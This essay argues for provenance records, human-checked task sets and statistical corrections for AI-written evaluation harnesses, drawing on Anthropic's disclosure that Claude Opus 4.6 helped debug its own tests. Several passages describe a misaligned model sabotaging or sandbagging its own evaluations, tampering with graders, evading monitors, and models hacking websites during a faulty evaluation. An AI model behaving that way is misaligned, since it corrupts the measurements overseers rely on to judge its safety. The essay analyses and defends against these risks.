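# Independence and provenance requirements for AI-written evaluation tooling

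## Why it matters who writes the tests

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs and to show outsiders how it compares with other models. Nearly all evaluations run on an evaluation harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, runs it, records what it does and turns the record into a score. People used to write this software, but AI models now do part of the work, sometimes on the tests that will measure them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published alongside the model in February, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations.

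Using an AI model to write tests saves time, but a mistake or bias in that model can pass into the test, which will then miss the same problem in the model being tested. This concern grows as companies move towards the automated AI lab, where AI systems do much of the research and engineering, including evaluations, under human direction. In such a lab, each model helps to train or test its successor.

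### From a coding task to a score

A published percentage depends on six parts of the harness: the task, the environment, the tool interface, the transcript parser, the grader and the aggregation. An invented coding task shows what each does.

A shop's billing program rounds amounts to the nearest cent. The shop wants half a cent rounded up, so that 12.5 cents becomes 13, but the program gets this wrong. The task consists of the program's files, a written instruction to repair the program, and thirteen tests that the model cannot see. The harness loads the files into an environment, usually a virtual computer with fixed limits on memory, processing power and time. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, Anthropic gave each task its own isolated container, guaranteed it the resources that the benchmark specifies and set a hard ceiling at three times that amount.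 These limits matter because a container that runs out of memory stops the program, and the harness then records a failure that doesn't measure the model's skill.

The model receives the instruction as its prompt and works through a tool interface, which sends its commands to the virtual computer and returns the output. A language model produces only text, so a transcript parser extracts the commands from what it writes. The model opens the file, changes a line, runs the program a few times and reports that the job is finished. Then the grader runs the thirteen hidden tests, the parser reads their log, and the attempt counts as a success if all thirteen pass. Ordinary code can do this grading, but another language model or a person more often grades an essay or judges whether the model deceived a user. Aggregation combines many verdicts into one figure. Anthropic ran each of the 89 tasks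 15 times, for 1,335 trials in three batches, and reported an average pass rate of 65.4% for Opus 4.6.

A bug in the parser can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. Suppose a harness holds 100 tasks and the model truly solves 60. The test software ends each log with a line such as "13 passed", and the parser accepts only lines that end in "passed". After a software update, ten of the solved tasks print "13 passed, 1 warning" instead, so the parser rejects them and the score falls to 50%. An engineer in a hurry asks a coding model for a fix, and the fix makes the parser accept any line that contains "passed". This restores the ten lost tasks, but it also counts fifteen tasks that the model failed, because their logs end with lines such as "12 passed, 1 failed". The harness now reports 75%.

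Which of these errors does more harm depends on what the test measures. If it measures useful skill, 75% is worse because it overstates the product's ability. If it measures whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, 50% is worse because it makes the model look safer than it is.

Real scores depend on the harness too. Anthropic measured GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model from its competitor OpenAI, at 57.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the harness it used for its own models, and at 64.7% with OpenAI's Codex CLI harness. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led by 7.9 points in the first comparison and 0.7 in the second. Anthropic's summary table gives the 64.7% figure. Both scores may be correct, since a model scores higher with a harness that suits it.

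A later correction to the same card does concern grading. Anthropic lowered the best single-agent score of Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 83.97% to 83.73%. An improved detection pipeline had flagged three cases, missed by the original pipeline, in which the model reached the answer by an unintended route. The change is tiny, but the published score had counted all three cases as successes.

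### Shared mistakes and deliberate ones

The parser bug would distort the score of any model. An error is more awkward when the test's author and the model under test share it. Suppose a model also wrote the thirteen tests for the billing program and calculated the expected answers with Python's standard rounding function, which rounds an exact half to the nearest even number, so 12.5 becomes 12. The model under test learned from much the same code and repairs the program with the same function. Its wrong answer matches the wrong test, so it passes, while a rival that follows the instruction and returns 13 fails.

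This is a common-mode error: one fault that makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. A little arithmetic shows why it matters so much. Say that a grader overlooks a certain kind of mistake one time in ten, and that a second reviewer does too. The chance that both overlook it is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two reviewers of a test each miss a problem one time in ten, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss it 0.1 × 0.1, or one time in a hundred. If they fail for the same reason, the second will almost always miss what the first missed. Both then miss the problem close to one time in ten, so the second reviewer has added almost nothing, though the report on the test will still list two checks.

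One likely source of such errors is model lineage, the descent of one model from another through shared base weights (the numbers a model acquires in its first, largest round of training), shared training data, or distillation (training one model on another's output). A successor model, a later model whose training or testing an earlier one helped to build, may inherit errors in any of these ways. Outsiders can find this inheritance hard to trace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists synthetic data from "other models" among the training material but does not name them. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critique of that card, says that the graders come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Graders may also prefer answers from their own family.

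Independence, the usual remedy, has two senses that are easy to confuse. Two checks are statistically independent when the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. An evaluator is organisationally independent when it has no stake in the result and nobody with a stake can overrule it. A developer that grades its model with a rival's model gains some statistical independence but no organisational independence. Auditors, who have rules on independence, call it a self-review threat when people have to judge their own earlier work. To assess either kind of independence, an outsider needs a provenance record showing which people and which model versions wrote, changed and approved each part of a harness.

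The errors described so far were unintentional. A separate worry is that a model might influence a test deliberately. This requires the stronger assumption that the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend and would not accept. Such a model might loosen the grader in a safety test, or tighten it in a test of dangerous capabilities so that its successor looks weaker than it is. Either change could look exactly like the parser bug. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists "targeted sabotage" of safety research and diffuse sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on it among the pathways to serious harm. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes test scenarios in which frontier models, acting as autonomous agents, sabotaged code and mislabelled material. Such case studies show that the behaviour can occur, but not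 how often it occurs in ordinary work.

A person who works through a sample of tasks by hand has a fair chance of finding an unintentional shared error. They are less likely to find deliberate changes, because a model acting to preserve its changes would avoid altering whatever it expects people to check.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 disclosure

In section 1.2.4.4 of the Opus 4.6 card, "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic wrote that it had used the model extensively, through its coding tool Claude Code, to debug the evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure that measures its capabilities.

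Anthropic did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6. It believed that its current training practices were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. But it acknowledged that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, its own "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand" or rely on a model for work that affects the integrity of an evaluation. Anthropic said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but did not say what they were or when they would be ready. It also did not say in that section which evaluations the model had worked on, how many changes it had made or who had reviewed them. The disclosure was voluntary and did not commit the company to anything specific.

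Both of Anthropic's grounds concern deliberate influence, and neither covers honest mistakes. A model with no hidden goals can still write the loose parser or the wrong rounding test, and a hurried engineer can approve it. The part of the disclosure relevant to this risk is the sentence about code that staff do not fully understand, and it is not reassuring.

The second ground is also partly circular. It rests on Anthropic's evaluations finding no misaligned goals, and the model had helped to debug evaluation infrastructure and analyse results. The same card reports that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing. The card also includes external tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, which reduce the circularity somewhat.

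Anthropic gave a longer defence in its Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6, published a few days later. In one appendix, it explained why it trusted its automated evaluation and monitoring tools. In another, it cited the model's continuity with earlier models as evidence against deception that undermines evaluations. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had reservations about several of the supporting claims. METR's agreement carries some weight because METR relied partly on its own measurements of Opus 4.6.

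Other readers were less comfortable. The blogger thezvi collected several reactions alongside his own in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford singled out the debugging passage and called for "independent third-party evaluators with real authority". He gave Anthropic credit for publishing so much, but held that transparency does not replace oversight, and complained that outside testers had too little time to do meaningful work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risk, did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous. But he was troubled that a company was evaluating its own model as the stakes rose, and thought the share of external evaluation should be rising too. He added that critics could not simply punish the most transparent developer, because it would be a worse sign if Anthropic stopped disclosing such things, and other developers do not disclose them even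 now. Neither man set out how independent evaluators would get their authority or what tooling they would use.

thezvi himself went furthest. Most of what appears in the card, he wrote, is Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no human supervision, and he added, without detail, that OpenAI had done the same with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. The claim about Anthropic is considerably stronger than what the company said, which was that it used the model a great deal for debugging and analysis. There are cases that fit it, though. A companion review, also titled *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the card on how Anthropic looked for sandbagging in its tests of dangerous capabilities: it drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts and had a Claude model grade them. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, another critical reading, has perhaps the fairest short verdict. In the words of *When the Evaluator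 Becomes the Evaluated*, the circularity of self-evaluation is "acknowledged but not resolved".

Later cards have not visibly resolved it. Neither the Opus 4.8 card of May 2026 nor Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, lists a section on evaluation integrity under time pressure in its table of contents. Both cards state that Anthropic ran the majority of evaluations in-house. Both also contain a new section, "Claude's review of this assessment", in which a Claude model comments on the alignment assessment of a Claude model. Such a review can be critical. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Claude's review of the August Risk Report raised one of his own worries, that a developer which knows what it will measure ends up managing the measurement. But a Claude model is poorly placed to notice problems that all Claude models overlook.

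Anthropic's August report rated the risk from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February, and cited increased uncertainty. thezvi also points to an evaluation that unintentionally gave models open access to the internet. Three incidents followed in which models hacked real websites, and Anthropic noticed them only during a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Nothing in his account suggests that a model wrote the faulty set-up, but the episode shows that a fault in a harness's environment can persist even at a company that publishes hundreds of pages about its testing.

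### How much of the work models do

The disclosure matters more because Claude appears to write most of Anthropic's code. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reported in June 2026 that the company puts Claude's share of the code merged into its codebase at more than 80%. The August Risk Report puts it at a "large majority" of code merged into production, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Both figures are self-reported, and neither isolates evaluation code, so the share of Anthropic's harnesses that Claude wrote could be higher or lower.

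Research is harder to count than code. On Anthropic's test of how far models can substitute for its researchers, thezvi gives scores of 62.8% for a model the company keeps for internal use and 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, one of its strongest models. Yet in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic said that Opus 5, whose research abilities it considers comparable to those of Mythos 5, was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. It also said it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. These figures and judgements are also self-reported, and the judgements have become harder to check as fewer useful tests remain. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic could no longer use benchmark tasks to rule out that the model had reached its threshold for automated research, the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. The company relied largely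 on its impressions of the model's work and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model had reached the threshold.

Outsiders have tested this reasoning once in some depth. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's February case that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, with access to unpublished Anthropic material. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and noted that it relied on internal evaluation suites that the public cannot see. This finding leaves open whether the risk is low. But the best available figures on how much Claude does at Anthropic come from Anthropic, and rest in part on tests that few outsiders have been able to inspect.

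### Four safeguards

Four safeguards could address these faults, but for AI-written tooling they are mostly suggestions or inferences from rules written for other purposes.

A provenance record that lists which models wrote a harness would show where a model has built or repaired the test of itself or of a close relative. A gold-standard task set, which people write, check and hold back as a fixed point of comparison, would expose a harness whose verdicts differ from human judgement, as happened with the rounding tests. Graders from a different lineage or organisation would catch mistakes and preferences that the author, grader and subject share because they are related. Outside evaluators, organisations that test a model they did not develop, would catch faults that run through the developer's whole harness by building their own tooling. One such fault is weak elicitation, in which the effort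 to draw out a model's best performance can fall well short. On one automated evaluation, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one.

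## Disclosing which models wrote a harness

Disclosure is the easiest of the four safeguards to implement. It does not fix a harness by itself, but the other three safeguards partly depend on it. A laboratory that wants a grader from an unrelated lineage has to know which model wrote the rest of the harness. An outside evaluator who borrows the laboratory's code has to know which parts to rewrite.

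Anthropic's disclosure about Opus 4.6 named no component and no reviewer. A useful provenance record goes through the six parts of the harness one by one. For each, it gives:

- the model that wrote the part, with its exact version
- the person who wrote it, or who asked the model for it
- the person who reviewed it, and what they did
- the date
- every later change, in the same detail
- whether the author is the tested model or a relative of it

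This list is an inference from ordinary software practice and from proposals about reporting on graders. Nobody appears to have adopted it as a rule for AI-written harnesses.

Exact versions matter because a company may give the same name to several checkpoints, the snapshots it saves during training. The checkpoint that repaired a parser in May could behave differently from the model the company releases in July. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) traced what publishers disclose about the ethical sourcing of 26 code-generating models. Across 77 documents, it found evidence attached to the wrong model or version, and it called for documents to state explicitly which version they describe.

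An engineer who requests code from a model and accepts the result makes fewer of the decisions than one who writes the code, so the record needs to show how much the person decided. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) sorts the steps of a literature review under three labels, which would also suit code. "Automated" work ran without anyone prompting each item. In "assisted" work, a system proposed or flagged material and a person decided. In "human" work, a person made the substantive choice without an automated verdict.

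### A sample record

Suppose a company wants to test a new model, M5, on the billing task and 99 others. Its record for three parts of the harness might look like this. The names and dates are fictional.

| | Task file | Transcript parser | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Okafor (person) | M4, version of 2 March, at Brandt's request | Brandt (person) |
| Date | 12 January | 9 March | 20 January |
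| Review | Brandt solved every task by hand | Brandt ran it on 20 saved logs | Okafor read all the code |
| Later changes | None | None | 3 June: M5, version of 1 June, rewrote 14 lines at Brandt's request; M5's own tests passed, no human review |
| Latest author's relation to M5 | None | Predecessor; its output was part of M5's training data | The tested model itself |

The company ran the final test on 5 June.

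The change of 3 June should get most of a reader's attention. M5, the tested model, rewrote part of its own grader two days before the final run, and the only tests of that change were also written by M5. The reader can ask the company to apply the January grader to the saved transcripts of the final run. If the January version passes 60 of the 100 tasks, and the June version passes the same 60 and 12 more, those 12 passes depend on M5's 14 lines, and a person can check them by reading the transcripts. If the company graded M4 in February with the January version, part of the gap between the two models' scores may also come from the change in grader.

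The parser may contain mistakes that M4 shares with its successor. Brandt's check of 20 logs gives some protection, and the record lets a reader work out how much. If a fault affects a share *f* of all logs, the chance that 20 randomly chosen logs contain no example of it is

P(no example) = (1 − *f*)^20.

The chance of seeing no example is about 12% for a fault in one log in ten and about 82% for a fault in one log in a hundred. Brandt would therefore probably have missed the rarer fault, even if a single example would have been enough to reveal it.

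The task file needs the least attention. No model wrote it, so M5's pass cannot be the result of a related model supplying the same wrong answers, although Okafor and Brandt may have made mistakes.

The company could replace the table with one line saying that its harness was "AI-assisted". That would be true, but it would also be true if M4 had only corrected the spelling in Okafor's comments. Readers would not learn that the tested model had changed its own grader. They also would not learn that people wrote and checked every task, which the company would want them to know.

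Records of this kind have already changed how researchers interpret a score. In *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries*, Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal (2026) audited their own archived material on models that turn compiled programs back into source code. The audit led them to ask how much the models relied on function names and similar hints in the input. Without those hints, the number of tasks solved fell from 42 of 154 to 7. They recommend preserving the provenance of results so that anyone can check that a score belongs to the intended prompt, data, checkpoint and number of tasks.

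### What the review entry can hide

"M5's own tests passed" is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose Brandt had asked for a parser that marks a task as solved when the log shows that the tests passed. That request doesn't specify how to treat "12 passed, 1 failed", so the model has to choose, and nothing in the code shows where it did.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) measured how often tests expose such choices. Mitsui, an independent researcher, built 40 small programming tasks, each with one deliberately open question, and had three models write 600 test suites for them. In 42.7% of the suites, every test would have given the same result under either reading of the question. Reviews by a model did not help much. For ten of the tasks, Mitsui gave a model the specification, the tests and the finished code and asked where the code might depart from what the user wanted.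 The model named the open question in only 4 of 30 reviews. When Mitsui pointed it at the requirement instead, it named the question every time, but its reviews made a median of seven points, most of them about something else.

Mitsui's remedy is a "decision pin", which records the open question, an input on which the two readings give different results, and the result a person chose. For the parser, the pin would hold the line "12 passed, 1 failed" and the verdict "not solved", and anyone could rerun it after each repair. Mitsui proposes pins for AI-written code in general. Attaching them to a harness's provenance record goes beyond that proposal but would take little extra work. The evidence comes from small functions with a single planted ambiguity, while a real harness has many unintended ones.

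### Ways of keeping the record

Most software teams already keep a partial record in a version-control system, usually Git. Each saved change, or commit, stores the new content, a date, an author's name and a message. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from this information and the previous commit's hash. Altering an old commit therefore changes every later hash, so an outsider who has noted a recent hash can detect the change. By convention, a "Co-Authored-By" line in the message can name a model. Anthropic's Claude Code adds this line by default, but users can turn it off.

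The commit hashes establish what changed and in what order, but not who made the change, because anyone with access can set the author's name, the date and the co-author line. An engineer who pastes code from a chat window leaves no trace of the model unless they add one. A cryptographic signature ties the commit to the holder of a private key, but the holder can sign code from any source. Teams also often merge many small commits into one, so a single co-author line can cover both a parser that a model wrote and a comment that a person corrected.

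Open formats for tracing AI-written code aim to record finer detail. Under Agent Trace, a specification that the maker of the code editor Cursor published in early 2026, the coding tool labels each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. Its record can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. The "unknown" label is useful for a harness, since much of its code comes from public libraries whose authors may have used models without saying so. But adoption is voluntary, and the format depends on engineers using tools that support it and on those tools reporting accurately.

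Signed build records cover a later stage, when source code is turned into the program that runs the evaluation. With in-toto, an open framework for securing this process, a project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a statement with the hashes of its input and output files. A verifier can then compare the hashes to check that nobody swapped a file between steps. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a related framework that uses the in-toto statement format to record which service built a program, from which source and with which settings. Its lowest build level requires only that a record exist. Higher levels require a hosted service to sign the record, and then to keep the signing key out of reach of the people whose code it builds.

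A reader who trusts the service and its keys can conclude that the program that produced the score came from a particular commit. The record does not show who or what wrote that commit, or whether it was any good. The loose parser from the billing example could have a flawless SLSA record. SLSA also has a newer track for source code, whose top level requires two trusted people to review every change to protected code. This is closer to the review row of the table, but two hurried engineers can still approve a change that neither understands. Jarmak adds that a review may be purely advisory, so code can still run after a reviewer has recorded a rejection.

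A laboratory could combine these tools. The evaluation log would give the commit's hash, the build record would show that the program came from that commit, and a signed in-toto statement could carry the authorship table, since the format lets users define their own types of statement. The signature would make it hard for the laboratory to deny or quietly revise the table later, but it would not guarantee that the table was accurate. If deliberate interference is the worry, logging software outside the model's control would have to write the record, because a model hiding a change could leave off the co-author line.

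### What current guidance covers

Existing guidance on reporting evaluations covers the grading model and run settings, sometimes in detail, but mostly omits who wrote the harness code.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a voluntary standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. If a model grades the answers, the developer should name the underlying model and any modifications, describe the grading process and state whether anyone compared the model's grades with those of people or other automated graders. The developer should also describe how it created the grading criteria. A company that had a model write the criteria would presumably have to say so there, which is the closest the standard's checklist comes to covering authorship. No item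 covers who wrote the parser, the environment or the grader's code. The standard also allows a developer to give sensitive details to an independent third party and print that party's statement in its report. A company unwilling to publish its provenance records could do the same.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, included a short section on evaluation code in its *Best Practice* of July 2026. The document recommends consistent version numbers, separate modules, and documentation of what the evaluation measures and what its limitations are. It also recommends logging the tested model's version and provider, the settings and the hash of the code commit. None of this covers authorship, but anyone with access to the repository can use the hash to find the commit and read any authorship recorded in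 its message. The document allows evaluators to improve prompts with a language model and recommends that they note what they changed, why, and with what effect. It does not include a recommendation to note which model suggested the change. The advice is non-binding and does not cover how evaluators should build their own evaluations, which is when most harness code is written.

The United States has a draft on the same subject, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft on 30 January 2026 as a set of voluntary practices and took comments until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the practices in turn. On reporting, it discusses sharing evaluation details, item-by-item results and transcripts, which cover the method, settings and results. None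 of the practices it discusses deals with who wrote the harness. NIST had invited suggestions for important practices missing from the draft, and disclosing the harness's authorship would have been a reasonable one.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's guidance for evaluators, is one of a series of blog posts by members of the AAIMES Network. It calls on evaluators to report the prompt and version of any model used as a judge, and how far people audited the automated scores. Evaluators should also disclose their relationship with the developer, so that readers can allow for possible bias. That reasoning extends easily to a model that wrote part of its own test, but the post applies it only to organisations and does not mention the authorship of harness code.

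Since 2023, the preprint server arXiv has required authors to report significant use of text-generating AI, in line with their field's standards for describing methods. A researcher who had a model write most of a benchmark's harness would arguably have to say so. But the rule doesn't require a breakdown by component or version, and it doesn't apply to system cards that companies publish on their own websites.

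The proposal closest to the last row of the sample table comes from Failure First, a small independent project that tests AI safety and sells related services. It suggests a disclosure card with five fields for every automated grader: identity, provenance, known limitations, conflicts of interest and stability over time. Under conflicts of interest, the benchmark's maintainers would state whether the company behind the grader also makes a model under test, and whether the grader was trained on any tested model's data. The card covers only the grading model, not the code around it. The project presents the card as a voluntary standard and hopes regulators will adopt it.

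The project's own sample card contains a disclosure that contradicts itself. The entry for whether the grader's vendor makes a tested model is marked "false", but the next entry explains that DeepSeek made both the grader and one of the tested models. The project also reports that its documentation listed 17,311 graded results when the database held 10,944. AI agents had repeatedly checked the figure against earlier documentation instead of the database, and a person found the error by querying the database. A provenance record that a model compiles from older summaries could be wrong for the same reason.

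### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

Some experimental evidence suggests that people check code more thoroughly when they know that a model wrote it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code Using Eye Tracking and IDE Actions*, Ningzhi Tang and colleagues (2024) asked 28 participants to check and repair code that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had written for three software projects. They told one randomly chosen group where the code came from and did not tell the other. People in the uninformed group often failed to notice that a model had written the code. The informed group searched more and performed better, but had a higher mental workload.

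The study was small and took place in a laboratory with eye-tracking equipment, where people may concentrate harder than they would under a release deadline. Its participants worked on ordinary software. It also compared telling people where the code came from with not telling them, so it cannot show whether naming the model version, or its relation to a tested model, would add anything. It does support showing engineers the record while they review a change. Readers of a system card, however, can't open the code and can only ask questions about it.

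If laboratories do not disclose which models wrote a harness, outsiders cannot reliably work it out from the code. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) tested three dedicated detectors and eight general-purpose language models on 18 programming problems, each with one solution by a person and one by each of seven code generators. Two of the detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, were right half the time, but only because they labelled almost everything as AI-written and half of the programs in each comparison were. Both scored zero on F1 for human code, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how much of the human code a detector finds with how often it is right when it labels code as human.

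Some general-purpose models did better. GPT-5-mini reached F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.95 when Djire simply asked it who had written the code, but only between 0.25 and 0.40 when Djire told it to consider the program's vocabulary and purpose first. When asked the simple question, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 71% of the time on code from ChatGPT and 33% of the time on code from CodeWhisperer.

Djire infers that detectors have a "half-life" and lose accuracy as new generators replace the ones used to validate them. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment shows detectors failing on unfamiliar generators but does not follow any detector over time. The sample is also small, and the generators are older than the models laboratories now use. A more basic problem for harnesses is that even a perfect detector of this kind would only separate human code from AI code, while the reader needs to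 know which model wrote the code. Djire also leaves code written by people and models together to future work, and the repaired grader in the sample record contains such code.

### When models write most of the code

A sceptic could object that disclosure will soon mean very little. Anthropic already says that Claude writes more than 80% of its merged code. Once nearly every file is labelled "written by a model", the label will no longer distinguish one file from another, and engineers will learn to ignore it as people ignore cookie notices. The extra care that informed participants took in the study by Tang and colleagues might then wear off, since they were reacting to something they could still regard as news.

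The objection succeeds against a yes-or-no label. It is much weaker against a record that gives the version, the component and the relation to the tested model, because these details still vary between changes when models write nearly all the code. Suppose models wrote 950 of a harness's 1,000 changes, 60 of those 950 touched the parser or the grader, and the tested model wrote eight of the 60. A person can carefully reread those eight before a release, which nobody would do for all 950. A simple filter on the record is enough to find the eight, without another model to summarise it.

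This reply is weaker for an automated lab that uses only its own models. Every author may then be the tested model or a close relative, in which case the relation column would hardly vary. The component and date would still help a reviewer choose what to read, but the record could not identify any part of the harness with an unrelated author. Failure First answers a similar complaint about graders by arguing that if everyone depends on one model, it is better for readers to know. That is right, but a reader who learns that one family of models wrote the entire harness still has no independent result to compare with the harness's results.

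## Keeping task sets written and checked by people

A gold-standard task set, whose tasks and answers people have written and checked, can supply such a result. The laboratory has to withhold it from the model under test and from any model that works on the harness. It could easily overlook the second precaution, because an engineer who asks a coding model to repair a grader often gives the model access to the whole code repository. If the repository contains the gold tasks, the model can make the grader give the right verdicts on those tasks without fixing the fault for other tasks.

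The laboratory runs the AI-written harness on the gold tasks the same way as on the others. People judge the transcripts without seeing the harness's verdicts, then compare their judgements with those verdicts. They have to investigate the disagreements before anyone relies on the automated score, since the fault may lie in the grader, the wording of the task or a person's reading. *Grading the Grader* (2026), a case study of an AI system that analyses data, explains that a grade alone can't show where the fault lies because it reflects both how often the system reaches the right answer and how well the grader recognises one.

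### What people write and what they judge

A benchmark can be "human-written" in several ways, and each protects against different faults. Tasks that people write, like Okafor's in the billing example, keep a model's mistakes out of the answer key and remove any advantage a model may have on tests it generated itself. But they don't correct a loose parser, which will accept "12 passed, 1 failed" on Okafor's task just as it would on any other.

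The laboratory would expose that fault if it ran a human-written grader or parser on the same transcripts as the AI-written version. The weakness of human-written code is that the programmer has to anticipate every correct solution.

A person reading a transcript can recognise a good solution that nobody anticipated, or notice that the model edited the tests instead of the program. But readers see only what the harness recorded, so they may miss that an attempt failed because the container ran out of memory.

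### Correcting the automated score

People can rarely read every transcript, but they can use a sample to correct the grader's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. They demonstrated it on data from fields such as astronomy and genomics. For a pass rate, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0, the method amounts to:

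corrected score = automated mean on the large set + mean of (human judgement − automated judgement) on the gold set

Suppose a grader passes 78% of 2,000 transcripts. On 200 separate gold transcripts, it passes 80% and people pass 72%:

| Gold transcripts | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

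The 20 false passes outnumber the 4 false failures by 16, so the grader's pass rate is too high by 16 in 200, or 8 percentage points. The corrected score is 0.78 + (0.72 − 0.80) = 0.70.

The uncertainty has two sources, the sample of grader errors and the sample of transcripts:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ 200 + variance of the verdicts ÷ 2,000)

A false pass counts as an error of +1, a false failure as −1 and a correct verdict as 0. The variance of the errors is 24/200 − 0.08² = 0.1136, and the variance of the verdicts is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716. The margin is 0.050, so the 95% interval is about 65% to 75%.

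If the laboratory had ignored the grader's errors, it would have reported 78% with a margin of under 2 points, and the interval would have excluded the corrected score. With only the 200 human judgements, it would have reported 72% with a margin of about 6 points. It would have needed roughly 308 human judgements to match the combined method, so using the grader saved about 108. Grading more transcripts automatically would barely help, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 4.7 points. Doubling the gold set would cut the margin to 3.8 points.

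A less accurate grader saves fewer human labels. According to *PPI++* (2023), inaccurate predictions can make the original method's interval wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* adds a weight, estimated from the data, that reduces the grader's influence when its verdicts are poor. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that when a grader is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, such corrections can at best halve the number of human labels needed. A laboratory testing its strongest model may well face this limit, because it has no stronger model to use as a grader.

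Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) present an open-source library for these corrections in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*. They report that, in a test on AI agents, it matched the precision of ordinary sampling with substantially fewer human labels. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) more cautiously recommends starting with automatic scores to organise a simple human sample, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost.

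### When the correction fails

Above all, the gold items have to represent the large set. The safest method is to draw both at random from the same pool. If people write the gold tasks separately, they may well produce shorter or tidier tasks, on which the grader makes fewer or different mistakes.

A difference in difficulty between the gold set and the large set is enough to make the correction wrong. In the table, the grader passes 97% of the work that people pass and 36% of the work that they fail. Suppose these rates also hold on the large set, but the tasks there are harder and only 40% of the work is correct. The grader would then pass about 60%. Subtracting the 8-point excess measured on the gold set gives 52%, which is still 12 points too high.

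Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 that also serves to correct the results of imperfect medical tests:

corrected score = (automated pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of correct work that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect work that it fails. This formula recovers the true 40% in the harder set. In the original example it gives 69%, close to the other method, but with a wider margin of roughly 8 points. It has its own assumption, that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. A grader that grades billing programs well and databases badly would violate that assumption if the gold set contained mostly billing programs.

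The grader must also be independent of the gold data. If engineers adjust it until it agrees with the 200 judgements, they can no longer use those judgements to estimate how often it is wrong elsewhere. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) avoids this by dividing the projects that people had marked into a training set, used to calibrate an automated marker, and a separate test set. Likewise, after a coding model repairs the grader, the laboratory needs to check it against gold transcripts that the model has not seen.

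The margin also depends on the transcripts being independent. Two hundred transcripts from ten tasks, each run twenty times, would give the laboratory much less information than the calculation implies, because the grader is likely to repeat the same mistake on every run of a task.

Tasks and reference answers can last for years, but the correction for the grader's mistakes applies only to the model whose transcripts people read. A successor may format its answers differently or find a new shortcut, and the grader will then make different mistakes. People therefore have to judge some new transcripts for every model.

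### How often human-written tasks are wrong

All this treats human judgement as the truth. Three audits in 2026 showed how risky that is.

SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three engineers to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500, which the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or at least 16% of the full set.

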